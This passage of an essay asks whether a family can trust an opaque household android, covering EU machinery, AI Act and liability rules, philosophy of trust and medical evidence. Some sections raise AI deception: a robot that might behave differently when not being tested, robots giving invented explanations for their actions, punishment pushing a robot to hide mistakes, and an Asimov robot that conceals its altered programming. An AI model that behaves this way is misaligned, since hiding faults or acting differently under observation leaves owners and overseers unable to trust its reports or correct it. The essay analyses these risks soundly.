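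For most machines, makers can do much of the assessment themselves. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, lists six categories that an outside body must assess. Two cover safety components and built-in systems that have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" and use machine learning to ensure a safety function.

In an android, the outside body has to assess only the built-in learning system that ensures the safety function. If a conventional speed limiter protects people, and learned networks only control walking and grasping, the body does not have to assess those networks, even though they are the part that nobody can read.

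The Regulation's definitions also don't explain "self-evolving". The plainest reading is a system that keeps changing after it is sold. Cristal Standards (2025), a blog about machine safety, describes a wider reading that also includes networks that have stopped learning, on the grounds that training has already made them hard to predict. This wider reading is a commentator's interpretation with no official status, but under it far more robots would need outside assessment.

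A planned update need not lead to a new assessment of the whole machine, because the Regulation defines a "substantial modification" as a change that the maker did not foresee or plan. Makers must instead consider the foreseeable evolution of a self-evolving machine in their original risk assessment. They can do this for a map that grows, but it is difficult for a network they have not yet trained.

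The Regulation may not cover a household android at all. It excludes household appliances for domestic use that fall under the European rules on radio equipment, and the family's android has Wi-Fi, which would bring it under those rules. A robot that walks around the house and lifts 70 kg is not much like a dishwasher, but it does similar work. The Regulation doesn't define "household appliance", so a court may have to decide whether the android is one.

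### The AI Act's new dates

The EU's AI Act sets further requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, including ones that protect people from dangerous products. These requirements were due to start applying in August 2026, but the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as biometric identification and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The change took effect three days after its publication on 24 July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

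The same law takes machinery out of most of the AI Act. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, including record-keeping, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. These must apply by 2 August 2028. Until they do, makers of humanoids have to follow the Machinery Regulation without them. Incident reports from a whole fleet would be very useful to the family if the authorities published them.

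The Omnibus treats updates to high-risk systems already on the market differently from the Machinery Regulation. If a maker introduced a model before the deadline, it can keep selling that model without meeting the AI Act's new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. A significant change ends this exemption, whether or not the maker planned it. The rule protects buyers from makers who use an old approval for a new product, but it also gives makers a reason to postpone improvements.

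### Standards that don't exist yet

A law such as the Machinery Regulation states goals, and technical standards explain how to meet them. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) reports that no standard recognised under the Regulation yet fully covers the safety of a walking humanoid. The standard for robots that need power to balance and the new edition of the standard for service robots are both unfinished.

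The Regulation requires, for example, that machinery be stable enough not to fall over. A humanoid that loses power can't meet this requirement in the way a bolted-down arm can. When a goal is out of reach with current technology, makers must get as close as they can under the Regulation. Without a standard, each maker and inspector has to judge what is close enough, so two certificates may not mean the same thing.

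China is trying to fill the gap with its own standards. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) describes a draft guideline from the industry ministry that was open for comment until 23 September. The draft proposes at least 100 key standards by 2028, including standards for testing, safety and grading what a humanoid can do. A high capability grade would not show that a robot rarely hurts people, and a more capable robot can have more ways to hurt them.

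The draft also proposes a unique identifier for each humanoid, which would help investigators trace a robot after an accident. But a maker can replace the program without replacing the body, so the identifier would need an accompanying record of software versions to show which certificate still applied.

### Evidence that a family can understand

The family might receive all the right evidence and still be unable to use it. Salehi Fathabadi argues in *The Trust-Safety Divide* that almost nobody except specialists can understand formal proofs of safety, and that regulatory inspectors struggle with them too. Her example is train operators who override a system that engineers have proved safe, because they can't see why it makes its decisions. Evidence that people can't follow may therefore lead them to rely on a system too little as well as too much.

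She proposes automatically translating proofs into evidence that suits the reader, and verifying that a robot behaves in ways that justify trust. Her paper is a research agenda, so it doesn't test whether this works. Measuring success by how much people trust the result is also risky, because a fluent explanation could reassure a family about an untrustworthy robot.

The family needs a short statement that is specific enough to be proved wrong, such as "Version 4.2 hits an adult hard enough to cause a bruise at most once in 100,000 hours of housework. We have not tested it with children." They don't need to follow the proof, just as people rely on lifts without reading the engineer's calculations. The statement should also include the inspector's name, who paid for the work and a date. With attestation, a phone could then check whether the robot in the kitchen is running version 4.2.

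A family can also check some claims directly. If the maker says the android's arm stops when it meets resistance, and supplies a force gauge and instructions, the family can test the arm every month. The test could reveal a worn sensor or a bad update, though it wouldn't prove that the arm stops in every situation.

### What liability adds

A maker that has to pay for injuries has a reason to prevent them, even if its customers can't check anything. Suppose a serious injury costs the maker €1 million and an android works four hours a day. The expected cost is €146 a year if the android causes one such injury every 10 million hours, and €14,600 a year if it causes one every 100,000 hours. At the higher rate, the cost would soon exceed the android's price, so no sensible maker would knowingly sell it and no insurer would cover it cheaply.

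The European Union has strengthened this incentive with Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on product liability, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive treats software as a product and holds makers liable for defects that their own updates introduce. Makers can't exclude this liability by contract.

Injured people normally have to prove that a product was defective, and a sealed program makes this very hard. The Directive therefore lets a court order the maker to disclose evidence. If the maker refuses, the court must presume a defect. A court can also presume one if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and a defect is at least likely. After an accident, the family might see records that they could not have obtained before it.

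Liability is still weak evidence that a particular android is safe. The maker may have misjudged the risk, since rare injuries are as hard for it to test for as for anyone else. Some countries also let a maker avoid paying if it shows that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, a defence that could suit makers of neural networks. A young company with few assets might go bankrupt after one serious accident, so it has less to lose from the next one than the people who live with its robots do.

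## Whether a record of good behaviour is enough for trust

Suppose the family has owned the android for ten years and it has never hurt anyone. They can't read its program, and they have no certificate from anyone who has. Some philosophers think a good enough record justifies relying on a machine nobody understands. Others think the family would also need to know why the android behaves well.

### Reliance and trust

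The philosopher Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), distinguished trusting people from relying on them. In her account, trusting someone means depending on their good will. Shoppers who worry that somebody might poison the food on the shelves can rely on other customers' fear of the security guards without trusting those customers. Immanuel Kant's neighbours relied on his regular habits to tell the time. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he wouldn't have betrayed them.

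Nobody has shown that a household android has good will, so on this account the family can rely on it but perhaps can't trust it. They can, however, trust or distrust its makers.

Baier also describes trust as putting something in another person's care, usually with some freedom to decide how to look after it. A babysitter who paints the nursery purple has overstepped that freedom, even if she meant well. The family gives the android similar freedom when they tell it to tidy up, and ten years of unloading the dishwasher don't show whether it would throw away a child's drawings while tidying.

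In her later lectures, *Trust*, Baier says that trusting people includes believing in their competence as well as their good will. The computer scientist Michael Fisher divides the trustworthiness of robots in much the same way in *Verifiable Autonomy and Responsible Robotics* (2019). Reliability means that the robot works dependably and predictably, and "beneficiality" means that it is trying to help us and not harm us. This distinction matters even if a robot has no feelings, because its program can pursue a goal that differs from the owner's.

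Ten years of unloading the dishwasher without a mishap is direct evidence that the android is reliable at that job, but much weaker evidence about its goals. If it is programmed only to finish quickly, it will look helpful as long as the quickest way to unload the dishwasher is also safe.

A robot's performance seems to have the largest influence on how much people trust it, according to a 2011 review of experiments that Páez cites in *Robot Mindreading and the Problem of Trust*. Páez found too little evidence to say whether people trust a robot more when they credit it with beliefs and intentions. But this research is about what makes people trust robots, and people can trust a robot that doesn't deserve it.

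### The argument that behaviour is enough

The case for relying on the android's record goes like this:

1. People reasonably rely on medicines, and on other people, without being able to inspect how they work.
2. What justifies this is a record of good results under test.
3. An android can have an equally good record.
4. The family can therefore be justified in relying on the android without inspecting its program.

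Medicine provides the best examples of people trusting something for its record without knowing how it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anybody knew how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for decades, and researchers still aren't sure why it helps. Aristotle noticed that a person with experience can do better than one who knows only the theory. In his example, somebody who has seen that chicken keeps people healthy can give good advice without knowing that it does so because it is lean.

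Doctors have also done serious harm by acting on explanations they hadn't tested. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer, because they believed this made the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed they were wrong. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, and stopped early because more of them were developing cancer and dying than in the comparison group. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, although researchers usually have a theory of why each one should work. A good trial, even without an explanation of why the treatment works, is therefore often a better guide for doctors than a good explanation that no one has tested.

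Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply this reasoning to medical software that nobody can follow step by step. They defend "computational reliabilism", the view that people are justified in believing a program's results if a reliable process produced them, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. If a program calculates doses of chemotherapy reliably, a doctor is justified in believing that the next dose is right. They take four kinds of evidence of reliability from earlier work on computer simulations:

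- Verification and validation, which compare the program's results with known solutions and with experimental data.
- Robustness analysis, which checks whether a result depends on some accident of how the model was built.
- A history of successful and unsuccessful uses.
- The judgement of experts.

This standard is more demanding than a clean record at home. The family has a short history of use and can do a crude robustness check by moving the lamp and the doll, but they have to get the rest of the evidence from the maker or an inspector. A history from one place may also not apply in another. Durán and Jongsma note that Watson for Oncology, a program that advised on cancer treatment, was not equally reliable in a New York cancer centre and a Copenhagen hospital.

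They are sceptical about making programs transparent. This usually means using a second program to show which factors led the first to its answer. The user sees a convincing picture, such as a map of the parts of an X-ray that mattered most, but has no reason to believe it is accurate. The second program may be as hard to understand as the first.

This objection is weaker than it seems. If a good record can justify believing a program that calculates doses, it can also justify believing one that explains them. Engineers could test such an explanation by changing the factor it cites and checking whether the answer changes. Durán and Jongsma accept that transparency can add to the evidence for reliability, and object only to treating it as a complete solution.

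They also deny that reliability determines what anyone should do. Suppose a program reliably detects that a premature baby has a raised risk of a dangerous infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and the baby might never fall ill. Both groups believe the program and want to be safe. Similarly, a family could be sure that the android bruises someone at most once in a thousand loads and still keep it away from a grandfather whose medicine makes him bleed easily.

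### Why the reasons for good behaviour matter

Critics of this argument point out that the family will rely on the android in situations that nobody has tested. An android that stops only for things it sees in good light, for example, could pass every test in a bright kitchen and still walk into a toddler in a dim hallway. The critics' argument has three steps:

1. Good behaviour under test carries over to a new situation only if whatever produced it still works there.
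2. Different processes can produce the same test results.
3. The results alone therefore don't show how the machine will behave in a new situation.

This argument grew partly out of a dispute about how to test whether machines are moral. In Alan Turing's test, a machine passes if people can't tell its conversation from a human's. Colin Allen and colleagues proposed a moral version, in which the conversation is about right and wrong. Thomas and Hussain (2023) object in *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test* that this version tests how well a machine talks, while morality is mainly about what an agent does.

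*Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* reports an experiment in which a representative sample of 299 American adults compared moral judgements written by people with ones written by GPT-4, an older language model. When they didn't know who had written each judgement, they rated the model's reasoning higher on almost every measure, including trustworthiness. They were judging text, so the result gives no reason to think that a robot running the same model would carry a hot pan safely past a child.

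Watching what a robot does would be better than talking to it, but a machine can still pass any test based on imitating people by deceiving its judges, or by behaving no better than a person when it could do much better. For example, a car with cameras on all sides shouldn't be approved with the same blind spots as a human driver, who can't look in every direction at once. The critics therefore want engineers to design robots whose reasoning others can follow, and to verify that this reasoning leads to the right behaviour.

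### Staying within what has been tested

Defenders of tested reliability reasonably reply that nobody should use a machine for anything its tests didn't cover. Regulators could approve a program for particular tasks, as they approve a drug for particular conditions. Its developers would test it on varied data to find out where it becomes inaccurate, compare it with whatever people use now, and keep checking it afterwards. Regulators might then approve the family's android for unloading dishwashers when only adults are in the kitchen.

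It is hard to notice when somebody has gone beyond the approved use. One neural network predicted pneumonia deaths more accurately than other methods. It ranked patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients, which was true because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. Using those rankings to decide who could go home would have put patients with asthma in great danger. The researchers chose a less accurate model that they could read and correct.

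People have drawn opposite lessons from this case. Those who favour readable models say it shows how a hidden pattern can kill. Those who favour testing say the network's predictions were correct for the question it was given, and the mistake would have been to use them for a different question. I think the second group describes the error correctly, but looking inside the network is still necessary. Checking the predictions against old hospital records would have confirmed them, because the patients in those records had received intensive care.

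Restricting use works better for a program that reads scans than for a household android. People buy an android to do whatever needs doing, including chores nobody thought to test. Conditions at home can also change without anyone planning it, for example when a neighbour drops in with a toddler while the android is unloading knives.

### Whether an android could give its reasons

Fisher thinks engineers can build robots whose reasons they can inspect. In his design, a separate program called a "rational agent" makes the robot's decisions, much as a pilot decides where to fly and what to do in an emergency. Ordinary control software does the rest, as an autopilot keeps an aircraft level and on course. The agent has explicit beliefs and goals and must have an explicit reason for each choice, so an engineer can check what the robot intends to do as well as what it does.

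This avoids much of the worry that explanations may be inaccurate, because the reasons are part of the program that makes the decision. But it covers only the decision. If the agent's rule is to stop for children and a vision network mistakes a child for a cushion, the android will follow its rule correctly and still walk into the child. Fisher himself warns that reading the code of an adaptive component may not reveal how it behaves, and asks instead for a precise description of its expected behaviour.

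The family can't inspect such an agent in a sealed android, and asking the android to explain itself is no substitute. Páez describes research on robots that explain their actions as a person might, without trying to describe how they really decided. Such an android might say it stopped because it saw the child, when it really stopped because of a shadow. The explanation makes the robot more pleasant to live with but, as Páez points out, it is strictly speaking false.

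In the continuing dispute over medical software, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, found some of the case for reliabilism compelling but still saw reasons for fear. They also discussed the difference between being justified in believing a result and being justified in acting on it. Durán and Jongsma, in *Response to our reviewers*, report that several critics questioned whether reliabilism could replace transparency or deliver trust.

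Another objection is that a more accurate program doesn't always lead to better results, because the outcome also depends on the people who use it. If a family knows that their android can't detect anything lower than 20 cm, they can pick toys up off the floor. An android that makes fewer mistakes, but in places nobody can predict, might cause more accidents in the same house.

### Whether people are any different

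Nobody can inspect a babysitter's brain either, and the reasons she gives for her actions may be ones she thought of afterwards. Páez cites the worry that people hold automated systems to a standard of transparency that no human meets.

Most of parents' confidence in a babysitter comes from what they already know about people, rather than from her record. Suppose she has worked 200 hours without a child being seriously hurt. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the risk of serious injury is 1.5% an hour, or about one injury every 67 hours. If parents had only her record to go on, hiring her would be reckless.

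Some of that knowledge comes from shared biology. Babysitters feel pain, know that children feel it too, and have spent their lives among other people. Parents can therefore expect a babysitter who is careful in the kitchen to be careful in the garden, and to react if a child starts choking, even though nobody has tested her. An android's abilities don't have to go together in this way. It might handle wine glasses better than any adult but fail to recognise a child in a Halloween costume.

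Reputation and punishment give people further reasons to behave well. A babysitter who neglects a child may lose her other clients or go to prison. The family's android has no career to protect, though its maker has a reputation to protect. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* predicts that future robots will act on something like beliefs, desires and values, and revise these as they learn from experience. Punishment might influence a robot like that, but it would also give the robot a reason to hide its mistakes. A family that depended on the robot's fear of punishment would be relying on it without trusting it, as shoppers do with a thief who fears the guards.

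Copying also changes the risks. Suppose each of 10,000 babysitters has an independent one in 10,000 chance of having a dangerous habit. It is almost certain that fewer than five of them have it. If 10,000 androids run one program with the same chance of containing a dangerous fault, probably none of them has the fault, but there is a one in 10,000 chance that they all do. The average number of dangerous carers is one in both cases, but only the androids could all fail on the same day. Copies also make evidence easier to share, since every other owner can be warned about a fault found in one home.

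Tablets of the same drug, like androids of the same model, are meant to be identical. But a tablet can't respond to signs that a trial is under way, and it doesn't learn or receive updates. A drug trial is therefore a better guide to how the next tablet will act than a test of an android is to what it will do next month.

### Two stories by Isaac Asimov

The robots in Isaac Asimov's stories have three laws built into their brains. They may not harm a human or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. They must obey humans unless this would break the first law. They must protect themselves unless this would break either of the first two laws.

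In "Evidence" (1946), a lawyer, Stephen Byerley, runs for mayor, and a rival claims that he is a robot. Byerley refuses an examination, so people can judge him only by his conduct. Susan Calvin, an expert on robots, explains that if he breaks one of the Three Laws of Robotics he can't be a robot, but if he obeys them all he may simply be a very good man. Byerley later hits a heckler in public, which convinces the voters that he is human. Calvin points out afterwards that a robot could have done this if the heckler was also a robot, and nobody had checked whether he was.

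Calvin would be happy to have a robot as mayor, because the laws would prevent it from harming people. A good man with the same record might become corrupt in office. The story therefore supports the critics of behavioural evidence, because voters who know why a candidate behaves well can predict much more about him than voters who know only his record.

"Little Lost Robot" (1947) is about telling machines apart. One robot at a research base has a weakened first law, which forbids it to harm people but lets it stand by while they come to harm. A physicist loses his temper and tells it to get lost, so it hides among 62 robots that look exactly like it. Calvin has to find it or recommend destroying all 63. She tries three tests, in each of which a weight seems about to fall on somebody:

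1. The robots can reach the person safely. All 63 rush to help, including the altered one.
2. The robots believe that electric cables in the way would destroy them. None of them moves, because the altered robot has persuaded the others that they would die without saving anyone.
3. The robots hear that deadly gamma rays lie in the way, but the rays are really harmless infrared. Only the altered robot has learned to tell the two apart, and it alone gets up.

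The early tests checked for the dangerous difference, which the robot was trying to hide. The last test worked because Calvin knew what the robot had learned at the base and used a difference it didn't think to conceal. A real family worried that their android differed from the approved model would do better to compare fingerprints of the two programs than to devise a cleverer test.

### How much opacity the stakes allow

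Páez proposes that people should tolerate more or less opacity depending on how useful the robot is and how much harm it could do. Someone who talks to a companion robot may not care how it chooses its words, but a clinic that gives the same robot to vulnerable patients has to make sure it won't damage their mental health. He doesn't think there is a formula for weighing usefulness against risk.

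Higher stakes make accuracy more valuable, even though they also seem to call for more transparency. Suppose a readable android injures someone once in 10,000 hours and an opaque one does so once in 100,000 hours. A family that chose the readable android on principle would accept ten times the risk. In 1,000 homes, at four hours a day, the readable model would injure about 146 people a year and the opaque one about 15.

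That choice is easy only because both injury rates are known. An error by a program that reads eye scans can leave a patient blind, but developers can measure its error rate by testing it on thousands of images with known diagnoses. Serious injuries from an android should be so rare that estimating their rate would take years, even with a large fleet. Opacity matters most for harms like these, which are unacceptably severe but happen too rarely to measure easily.

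The two views come closest to agreeing about the dishwasher claim, which covers one job in one kitchen with adults who are used to the android. A defender of tested reliability would accept it after the android had done about 3,000 loads without a fault while running the same program. Critics would have little to add because the claim barely goes beyond what was tested, but they could still ask whether the android behaves differently when nobody is testing it.

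Reliabilists and their critics disagree more about the claim that covers every chore and every visitor in the house. A reliabilist could accept it based on a fleet's record, robustness checks and the judgement of experts who had studied the program. A critic would answer that no fleet has encountered every visitor. Before leaving the android alone with a toddler it has never seen, the critic would want to know what makes it stop for a person.

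Neither side can support the claim that the android never strikes anyone, anywhere. Reliabilism concerns processes that work most of the time, so it can't justify "never". The critics demand verification, which is the right kind of evidence, but engineers can prove such a claim only for a model of the android and its surroundings, and they have no such proof for the trained networks that move its arms.
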